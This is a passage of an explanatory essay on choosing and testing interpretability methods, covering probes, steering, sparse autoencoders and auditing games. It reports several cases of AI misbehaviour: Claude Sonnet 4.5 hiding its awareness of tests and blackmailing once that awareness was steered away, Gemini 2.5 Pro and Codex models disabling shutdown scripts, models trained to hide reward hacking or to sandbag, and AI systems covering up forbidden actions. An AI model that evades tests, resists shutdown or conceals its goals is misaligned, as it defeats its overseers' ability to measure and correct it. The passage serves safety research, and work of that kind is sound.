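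Asking a model about itself doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation would help a child learning addition, but it would mislead an engineer who wants to know why the model gets some sums wrong.

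In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and offers help without waiting for the right question. They compare it to a teacher whose success depends on how much the student learns. They also propose that researchers question a model while switching parts of it on and off, as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and check whether its explanations fit the results.

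Kim and colleagues argue for a research programme and illustrate it with hypothetical examples. They acknowledge that the approach may miss important behaviour and is a poor choice for high-stakes safety work if the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method and every conversation goes differently. The findings on fluent explanations matter even more here, because a model that adapts to its listener could become very good at making the listener feel that they understand. Someone therefore has to ask the listener what-if questions afterwards and check the answers without the model's help.

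### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tested whether people can learn from a model something that no human teacher could have told them. The model was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person.

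The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept only ideas that were teachable and new. To test whether an idea was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on examples of it and checked that this version's play improved on new examples. An idea counted as new if AlphaZero's own games reflected it better than human games did. They then chose chess positions in which each remaining idea mattered.

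Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. Next, they studied positions along with the moves AlphaZero chose. Finally, they tackled new positions that involved the same ideas. All four did better than they had at the start.

The players were given only examples, with no definitions or reasons in words. They seem to have acquired something close to what Strevens calls grasp, the ability to recognise an idea in a new position. The final positions also served as what-if questions, with AlphaZero's own choices as the answers. But there were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. It is also not yet known whether the players can use the new ideas in their own games, where nobody tells them that there is something to find.

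## Choosing an interpretability method for a task

Researchers had to search AlphaZero's activations to find chess ideas that were new to grandmasters. The Austrian phone customer needed only a true what-if statement, which the credit agency could have produced by running its assessment again with different data. Both tasks require understanding, so knowing the right form of explanation doesn't determine which method to use. Looking inside a model takes more work than running it again, so it is worth doing only if easier methods can't supply what the task needs.

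### From the task to the method

Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes invents refund rules, and an engineer has to stop it by Monday. The choice of method could go like this:

1. Name the task. The engineer wants to repair the chatbot, not to write a paper about it or to explain a refused refund to a customer.
2. Derive what the explanation must supply. She needs a cause that she can change by Monday, and some idea of what else the change will affect.
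3. Pick the form. This is a job for a mechanism, though perhaps a shallow one that goes no deeper than the instructions and documents the chatbot receives.
4. Try the cheapest method that could supply it. She reads the chatbot's written reasoning, notices that it keeps citing an old holiday offer, and deletes the offer from its instructions.
5. Move to a costlier method only when that one fails. If the chatbot goes on inventing rules without the offer, she can look at its training data and then at its activations.

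The word "could" in step 4 rules out some easy methods. Testing a model on another thousand questions is easy, but it can't guarantee anything about how the model would answer other questions. Step 5 requires the engineer to decide beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise she may stop at the first explanation that sounds right.

Step 4 is close to what Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "method minimalism". The post recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before building anything complicated. Another method that takes little effort is the prefill attack, in which researchers force the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Which methods take the least effort depends on the team. A team that has trained the replacement network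 for attribution graphs can draw a graph quickly, but for most people that would be a large project.

There is some evidence that starting with cheap methods has advantages beyond saving money. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The paper also points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models tend to keep private, so an outsider studying such a model may have only the cheap methods.

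### Six tasks

The table applies the procedure to six common tasks.

| Task | Form, and what it must supply | Methods, roughly cheapest first | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee a bound | Derivation: a limit that holds for every input in a stated class | Run every input, if there are few enough; otherwise a compact proof | The limit is too loose to use, or relies on numbers measured only on samples |
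| Monitor at scale | Often no explanation: a reliable warning sign is enough | A probe; a second model that reads whatever the probe flags | Reviewers can't keep up with the false alarms, or a new kind of bad case gets through |
| Find the cause of a failure | Mechanism: what makes the difference between failing and not failing | Read the written reasoning and change the prompt; use autoencoders to suggest causes and patching to test them | Changing the supposed cause leaves the behaviour as it was, even with backup parts switched off |
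| Repair it | Mechanism: something to change, and what else the change affects | Change the prompt; fine-tune on better data; steer or edit the model | The fault returns when someone rewords the request, or the model gets worse at something else |
| Let a person contest a decision | Understanding: which facts about them mattered, in terms they can dispute | Rerun the model with one fact changed; use feature attribution to choose which facts to try | The person can't tell what to dispute, or the model's decision stays the same when the fact changes |
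| Learn from the model | Understanding: an idea the learner can use on new cases | Ask the model; study examples of its choices; search its activations for ideas that people lack | The learner does no better on new cases than someone who had the same practice without the explanation |

A project may need several rows. Repair usually starts with finding a cause, and a company that repairs a model may want to monitor it afterwards.

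A method that suits the task may still not suit the person who will use the explanation. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist deciding whether to trust an AI diagnosis. The radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis relied on something clinically relevant, and a map of influential pixels doesn't show that. A circuit analysis that reports only that layers 7 and 9 interact is similarly little help to a developer looking for a bug. Even researchers who set out to be useful often don't make their work usable enough. For 21.8 per cent of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer marked the work as not actionable enough.

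Researchers can also check any method that looks inside a model by running it on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method's explanation of it looks just as good, the explanation of the real model isn't evidence about what training put there. Méloux and colleagues report that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce equally plausible explanations of random networks. A similar failure occurred in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the few that would pass by chance.

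### Monitoring a million interactions

Of the tasks in the table, monitoring is the one where explanation matters least. Suppose a company wants to catch people who use its model to plan fraud, and 100 out of 1,000,000 interactions are fraudulent. A probe catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are right: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 per cent

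Even when a probe has an error rate of only 1 per cent, more than 99 of every 100 alarms it raises are false, because innocent interactions outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to 1.

Whether this probe is good enough depends on what the company does with an alarm. The probe is terrible for closing accounts automatically, because 9,999 of its alarms would come from innocent interactions and only 90 from bad ones. It is quite useful for choosing which conversations to send to a reviewer. If each conversation takes two minutes to read, reviewers would find 90 of the 100 bad cases in about 336 hours, while reading everything would take more than 33,000 hours.

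By the same arithmetic, the company would improve the share of correct alarms more by reducing false alarms than by catching more bad interactions. Catching every bad interaction would raise that share only to 1.0 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.3 per cent. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe could wrongly flag only about one innocent interaction in 11,000.

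A second check on the flagged interactions may be easier to build than a probe that good. Suppose a language model reads the 10,089 flagged conversations, and it also catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It sends the reviewers 81 bad conversations and about 100 innocent ones, so 45 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, and the review takes about six hours. However, the company misses nine more bad conversations. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag crime novelists, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

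These calculations don't include an explanation of how the model represents fraud. Such an explanation would matter only if it lowered one of the error rates, which it might. For example, someone who discovers that the probe detects the topic of a conversation rather than the user's intention could add crime fiction to the training examples as harmless cases. But a reviewer would probably find the same problem in an afternoon by sorting a hundred false alarms by hand.

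Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expected a classifier built from the nameable features of a sparse autoencoder to handle kinds of text not seen in training better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They mention one exception, in which the autoencoder seemed to help detect personal information, though it did worse than the probe when the text was only in English.

A probe needs labelled examples, and a company that has just heard of a new kind of fraud may have none. The single neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested as detectors need no labels, and they generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages. So the company might reasonably start with neurons and switch to a probe, which usually does better, once reviewers have labelled enough cases.

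### A test that the model recognised

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These tests measure how often a model does something its developers would not want, such as blackmailing someone, when given the opportunity. According to Google DeepMind's account, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. Sonnet had become much better at detecting tests, and when it detected one, it chose the most ethical action. The result therefore gave little information about how the model would behave outside tests.

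Anthropic wanted to estimate how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. More realistic tests are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model, and most test material that is easy to produce is of this kind. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering instead. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the method as taking the difference between the activations for two prompts, one along the lines of "you're in a test" and the other "you are talking to a real user".

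If activations had only two numbers, the test prompt might give (3, 1) and the real-user prompt (1, 2), so the difference would be (2, −1). Whenever the model later computes an activation, say (4, 0), the researchers subtract the difference, and the model continues from (2, 1). Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers also have to choose how strongly to subtract.

With this direction removed, Sonnet misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time. Nobody had explained how the model recognises a test, but this purpose did not require an explanation. Google DeepMind also reports that features from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, performed no better than a direction from a single pair of prompts.

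The 8 per cent figure is less certain than the conclusion that 0 per cent was wrong. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because the direction might contain something besides awareness of tests, such as some of the model's reluctance to do harm. Subtracting that would cause misbehaviour that wouldn't otherwise occur. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility but don't think it happened here. They also report that several other directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so the measured rate depends on which direction a researcher picks.

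One check would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If those also raised the rate, the 8 per cent would reflect the disruption to the model more than its lack of suspicion. An auditor who only has to decide whether to trust the original test can accept much of this uncertainty, but it is too much for someone forecasting how often the model will misbehave in real use.

### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

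The second case from the same post needed no access to the model's internals. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a terminal, where it had to run a command to get each one. It then received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down, although it had not finished the series. Gemini had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, in some cases even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

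AI safety researchers have long worried that an AI might prevent people from switching it off. When Gemini did this, researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether the behaviour was as bad as it looked or had an innocent explanation. They first read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused because it had been told both to finish a set of problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it finishing, and it sometimes put the problems first. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, and they did not investigate further.

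Gemini's written reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, because it could have been misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition when it had actually used a different one. The explanation is credible because changing the prompt intervened on the supposed cause.

This doesn't rule out every other explanation, though. A model with a mild preference to keep running would also have complied if the order was firm enough. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could set up the same conflict without a shutdown. For instance, they could tell the model that asking for the next problem will delete the remaining ones, and give it access to the deletion script. If Gemini disables that script just as often, a preference for finishing the problems is enough to explain its original behavior, without assuming a preference against being shut down.

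A developer who only wants Gemini to accept shutdowns can use the clearer prompt without settling this question. But that prompt may not work as well on other models. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind guesses that such models tend to seek out anything that resembles a coding puzzle, but this is unconfirmed because the weights are private.

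### When nobody knows what to look for

Steering and prompting worked in these two cases because the researchers already suspected a particular cause. A probe for a model's awareness that it is being tested is easy to train once someone has thought to look for it. Methods that take more resources are most useful before researchers have a specific cause in mind.

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, they reduced the error with which an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, but they couldn't say how a given amount of error affected the features' usefulness. They learned much more when they switched to proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the end-task during research. Nanda reports that the autoencoders did worse than probes and steering when the team already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change,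 but were good for suggesting possibilities when the team had no idea what was going on in a model.

While studying why language models make things up, two researchers came across features that seemed to be active only when the model had learned facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about something when it would normally answer "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. Nobody would have trained a probe for this, because it hadn't occurred to researchers to look for it.

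Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, can play a similar role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which its output could not have shown. AI agents with access to the method also did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Because the descriptions can contain made-up details, the researchers confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. This approach seems right for finding a cause, since a simpler method can often test what a compute-intensive one proposes.

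Low-effort methods sometimes fail because the model leaves no reasoning to read. In notes from November 2025, Anthropic describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, which is about chance. The model answered with a single letter, so its output gave no clue as to why.

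The researchers traced the drop to the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option. These heads attended less to that option because features that detect harm interacted with a feature related to refusal. Steering against that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, or about 120 of the 129 questions, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

Suppressing a refusal feature would be a strange repair, however, because a developer probably doesn't want the model to give correct answers to somebody who has just announced a harmful purpose, and would prefer an open refusal to a wrong letter. It might also make the model comply with other requests it ought to refuse. Orgad and colleagues' checklist for useful interpretability includes the criterion that an intervention should have its intended effect without damaging other abilities.

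Better training data is normally the easier fix, but developers have to repair the model internally when every example contains the same misleading cue and nobody can remove it. For instance, a capable model might notice in all of its training tasks that it is in training, and learn to behave well only then. In another supervised project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang looked for a way to stop a model from learning such a cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by identifying the directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts and removing them during fine-tuning, so that the model could not rely on them.

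### Two teams change their aims

In its post, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also announced that it had given up its years-long effort to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It had turned instead to problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

Part of the reason was disappointment that sparse autoencoders still left a substantial error, which showed no sign of going away, and that backup components kept spoiling causal experiments. Researchers also had new opportunities. They could now study models that recognise tests or resist shutdown, which until recently they could only speculate about. They had also become better at training models with a known hidden goal for other researchers to try to find.

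The team now starts a focused project by choosing a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. Then it looks for a proxy task on a current model. The researchers judge a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can confirm on an objective task, even something as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do. If it hasn't, they usually try something else.

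Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

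The two teams draw different lessons about methods that take little effort, such as reading a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind's researchers were surprised by how much they could learn from it, and no longer believed that examining a model's internals was inherently more rigorous. Lindsey expects it to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, reading will fail more often at step 4 of the procedure, and more tasks will need probes or other methods that use activations.

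Lindsey's other reason is that real incidents now need explaining. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in the situation prompted it to act, and they have to explain the causes to the public. So a single investigation can require both a mechanism and an explanation that people without training can understand.

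The agreement between two leading teams is not strong evidence that they are right, because they are not independent. Lindsey commented on a draft of the Google DeepMind post, and his team's work on Sonnet is its opening example. Both teams also work at companies that release powerful models every few months and need someone to check them. An academic group without those models or deadlines may have good reasons to choose differently.

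### The objection from curiosity

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the main objection in a comment under Google DeepMind's post. He thinks that asking how research will have an impact, and whether it will be useful within ten years, steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity and whose uses are nearly impossible to predict. Ngo asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had come up with them.

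The post had already conceded that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that the pragmatic approach it recommends may sacrifice some of them. Its authors disagree about how much undirected research there should be. But they think the field already has more than its results justify, because many researchers enjoy that kind of work most, so the next researcher would probably do more good by being pragmatic. They also say a two-week limit still allows work on hard problems, because a researcher can drop one approach after two weeks and try another on the same problem.

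In the comments, Rohin Shah, whom the authors credit with reaching many of their conclusions first, replies that most progress comes from incremental work. Ngo then clarifies his position by distinguishing engineering, which makes models somewhat safer, from science, which could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. If the science succeeds, he says, we will know in advance that a model is safe. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science and worries that pragmatic interpretability could drift from engineering into collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Shah argues that engineering might well prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would.

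To some extent, Ngo and Shah want explanations for different tasks. Ngo wants something close to a guarantee, which a partial understanding of some behaviours can't provide, but that understanding may be enough for Shah, who wants to reduce the risk. They also disagree about whether the incremental work reliably lowers the risk at all, so their disagreement isn't a misunderstanding.

The rest of the dispute depends on how early a good idea shows promise. A researcher can spend a year trying 26 ideas for two weeks each, or working on just one. Trying 26 is far better if promising ideas usually produce a result within two weeks, but it discards all of the deepest ideas if those look like failures for their first eleven months. Nobody seems to have measured how long good interpretability ideas take to show promise. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that the time limit should be longer in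 areas where experiments take longer, such as designing new architectures.

Their best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, doesn't entirely support their argument. By their account, it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The team found that the model blackmailed people more often, and only then saw what the result was good for. Lindsey says he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. In another of his projects, a team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. That gave the team its first practical question, which was whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. The authors reply that this team has two advantages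 most researchers lack, unusually good judgement and first access to new models, so almost anything it tries may turn up something interesting.

Cammarata's essay on neurons is a more recent case for patience, since it came out of many months of study with no practical task in mind. But the car feature that seemed to be stored among dog neurons came from a circuit that he and a colleague had found in 2019, and by his account the misreading shaped research for years. A practical task might not have exposed the mistake, but a prediction could have, because the two researchers could have checked whether any later neuron recovered the feature. Google DeepMind's researchers would count such a prediction as a proxy task, and making it would have left the pair almost as free to follow their curiosity.

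## Testing whether an explanation did its job

A researcher can check an explanation of a network by using it to predict what the network will do. A correct prediction is evidence that the explanation is true, but not that it helped the person who asked for it. An engineer may learn why a chatbot invents refund rules and still take just as long to fix the problem. To find out whether the explanation helped, researchers have to observe people using it or find a reliable proxy.

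### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of testing, which get cheaper as they move away from the end-task.

| Level | What happens | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of an explanation | Specialists' time and a careful design |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people do a simplified task | Volunteers predict a model's output | Payment and ethical approval, and the simplified task may leave out what matters |
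| Functionally-grounded | Nobody takes part, and researchers compute a formal measure | Counting the branches of a decision tree | Little, once somebody has shown that the measure tracks what people can do |

At the first level, they recommend comparing a method's explanations with ones people write, since a doctor who wants an explanation can often ask a colleague. Studies may shorten the specialists' task, which makes more specialists willing to take part.

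At the second level, participants can choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The first task measures only which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer one that is long or full of jargon. The other two are what-if questions, and an answer is correct if it matches what the model would do, even if the model is wrong.

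The third level suits methods that aren't ready for a study with people, or cases where such a study would be unethical. But a method that produces shorter decision trees is an improvement only if earlier experiments showed that people can use shorter trees better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagine a large matrix with real tasks as its rows and methods as its columns. Each cell would record how well a method served a task, such as how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. Software could then estimate the empty cells, much as a film service predicts which films a viewer will like. Suppose a short tree raises doctors' accuracy by 8 points and a list of influential features raises it by 4. Suppose also that the tree raises the accuracy of social media moderators by 6 points, but nobody has tested the list with them. If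 the two tasks require similar things from an explanation, the list should add about 3 points for moderators, since it helped doctors half as much as the tree did.

Two tasks may be similar if the people doing them have about the same time and expertise, and if both tasks concern a single decision rather than a model's general patterns. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator both must judge one case quickly, while a scientist with a large genetic data set may have days. These are hypotheses, and testing them is expensive because each pairing of a task with an explanation method needs a study in a real application.

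### The proposals of 2026

Most of that matrix would still be empty. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explaining AI models, from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a study with users. The figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88 per cent of a sample of 25.

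In a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods, fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Most still found the methods at least moderately helpful, although people who found them useless may have been less likely to answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want more studies of whether explanations help with specific tasks, such as debugging, alongside automated measures. Doshi-Velez and Kim would rely on an automated measure only after experiments with people have validated it. Researchers can meet both requirements by validating each measure against one named task. Suppose a bank tests four kinds of explanation with staff who look for wrong credit decisions. The staff catch 40, 46, 52 and 58 per cent of the errors, and an automated score ranks the four kinds in the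 same order. The bank can then use the score to screen new variants for this task, though four data points are weak evidence. It has no reason yet to use the score for explanations meant to help customers contest a decision.

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to do something they would not otherwise have done. They grade the proposed action on how concrete it is and how well the researchers have validated it. "Could inform safety research" scores low on both. They give a much higher score to a robotics project whose researchers estimated which training demonstrations were harming a robot's performance, and matched the best existing results with only 33 per cent of the data. Orgad and colleagues don't dismiss exploratory work that scores low, because others may build on it.

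Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade methods on five tiers:

1. The model is accurate, and the explanation is faithful to it and relevant to the task.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations without excessive effort.
3. The explanations are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works on dozens of different datasets and tasks.
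5. The explanations lead to a new experiment or intervention, and the result confirms them.

The main example is a method that looks for genes that act together in a heart disease. Biologists reviewed its candidate pairs, mixed with middle-ranked and random pairs, without knowing how the method had ranked them. This control matters because an expert can often think of a plausible story for any pair. The method does well on the tiers, but this is weak evidence for the framework because developing the method inspired the framework's principles.

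The November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez and colleagues includes four tests with people:

- Predict: participants read explanations of a model and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
- Identify: they look for the cause of an error, and researchers record their accuracy and speed.
- Intervene: they propose fixes, and researchers count how many work.
- Agree: several people explain the same component, and researchers measure how far they agree.

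The first three are small versions of forecasting, diagnosis and repair. Agreement is further from any end-task and is easy to overrate. Suppose two people sort 100 features into "about language" and "other", and each puts 90 of them under "about language". By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. If they agree on 90 per cent, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Even with a kappa of 1, both people could be making the same mistakes.

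These tests cover only one of the survey's five dimensions. The other four concern how the explanation relates to the model: whether it attributes the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it still holds when the random seed or wording changes, and whether the components it names cause the behaviour.

### Does the content of the explanation help?

For the prediction test, the survey measures an explanation's utility as

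utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it).

Suppose an insurer's model sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate", and the insurer wants its staff to be able to predict the model's decisions. To test whether explanations help, a researcher randomly assigns 600 people to three groups of 200. Everyone studies the same ten past claims with the model's decisions, then predicts its decisions on 20 new ones. The first group gets no further help. The second also reads an explanation of each past decision. The third, an important control, reads a text of the same length that explains nothing, such as a description of the claim form.

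| Group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% |
| Explanation | 72% |
| Empty explanation | 71% |

By the survey's formula, the real explanation adds 72 − 60 = 12 points. But the empty explanation adds 11, so the content of the real one adds only 1. Perhaps having something to read made people look at each claim for longer.

Even that one point may be luck. Each group made 200 × 20 = 4,000 predictions. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference between the last two groups is

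√(0.72 × 0.28 / 4,000 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 4,000) ≈ 0.010,

or about 1 point. A 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −1 to +3 points. The true interval is wider, because predictions by the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

The 60 per cent also needs a baseline. If the model pays 60 per cent of claims, someone who always answers "pay" would score as well as the first group, so that group may have learned nothing from the ten examples. It would also be useful to test a group that gets ten more examples instead of the explanations. If that group scored 78 per cent, the insurer should show its staff more examples.

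The test claims should also separate features that tend to occur together. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mentions only male doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish might respond to doctors or to men, and sentences about male doctors can't show which. Similarly, if every large claim in the insurer's test came from a new customer, staff who thought the model used the claim amount would score as well as staff who thought it used whether the customer was new. The test should therefore include large claims from existing customers and small claims from new ones.

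The test should also include claims that the model gets wrong if the staff will have to catch its mistakes. The experiments with apartment prices showed that this is a different skill from anticipating the model's predictions. Asking participants whether they now understand the model can't replace these tests, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth.

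### The record of sparse autoencoders

Researchers who developed sparse autoencoders mostly measured how well a few active features could reconstruct a model's activations. A common measure is

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

If the two errors are 29 and 100, the explained variance is 0.71. Researchers hoped that an autoencoder could score well with so few features only if it had found the ones the model uses.

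Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent, so the failure isn't inevitable. But one of the others recovered just 3 of the 3,200 under the same conditions, even though its explained variance was about 0.67.

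Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations with some of their parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. By the standard measures, these were nearly as good as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
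| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison doesn't show that trained features are no better than random ones, because one of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction in that version could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so a direction that started at right angles to a true feature could reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, on a scale where 1 is identical. But a measure that barely separates the two columns isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found what the model uses.

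Practical tasks offer a different kind of test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on a model's activations, picked the best on one set of data, and measured its accuracy on another. Then they repeated the process with classifiers built on autoencoder features added to the options. Using separate data to choose and measure matters because anyone who tries enough autoencoders will find one that does well on a particular test by luck.

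The practitioner picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this when data was plentiful, so they also tried harder conditions, but autoencoders gave no average advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. They often did worse than simple logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one such task, detecting the phrase "living room", one of the classifier's eight features was described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

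*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how its two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. In one case, letting the autoencoder classifiers use every word of a text, not just the last, raised the share of tasks on which they did best from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary classifiers were still using only the last word. When one of them could use every word too, the share dropped to 8.7 per cent.

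They also found that newer autoencoders, which reconstruct activations better, were not significantly better at these tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the Google DeepMind team was similarly disappointed when it tried to detect harmful intent in prompts.

Autoencoders showed the most promise for exploration. One feature picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. Ordinary probes could find the same errors, but Subhash and Josh say the autoencoder made this considerably easier. They suggest that a test with a short time limit might show an advantage that didn't appear in their accuracy scores.

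### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a fault and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. This is closer to an auditor's actual task than a demonstration by researchers who already know the answer.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. The result shows that a blind audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to show which tools were responsible. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer.

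Later games addressed some of these limits. In a 2025 game, the hidden fault was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies did not identify the sandbagging models. Another group replaced the human auditors of Marks's model with AI agents, which can repeat the audit from scratch as often as researchers like.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, into separate models in two ways, then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways (14 × 2 × 2 = 56). An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which succeeded if any of them was right.

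| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
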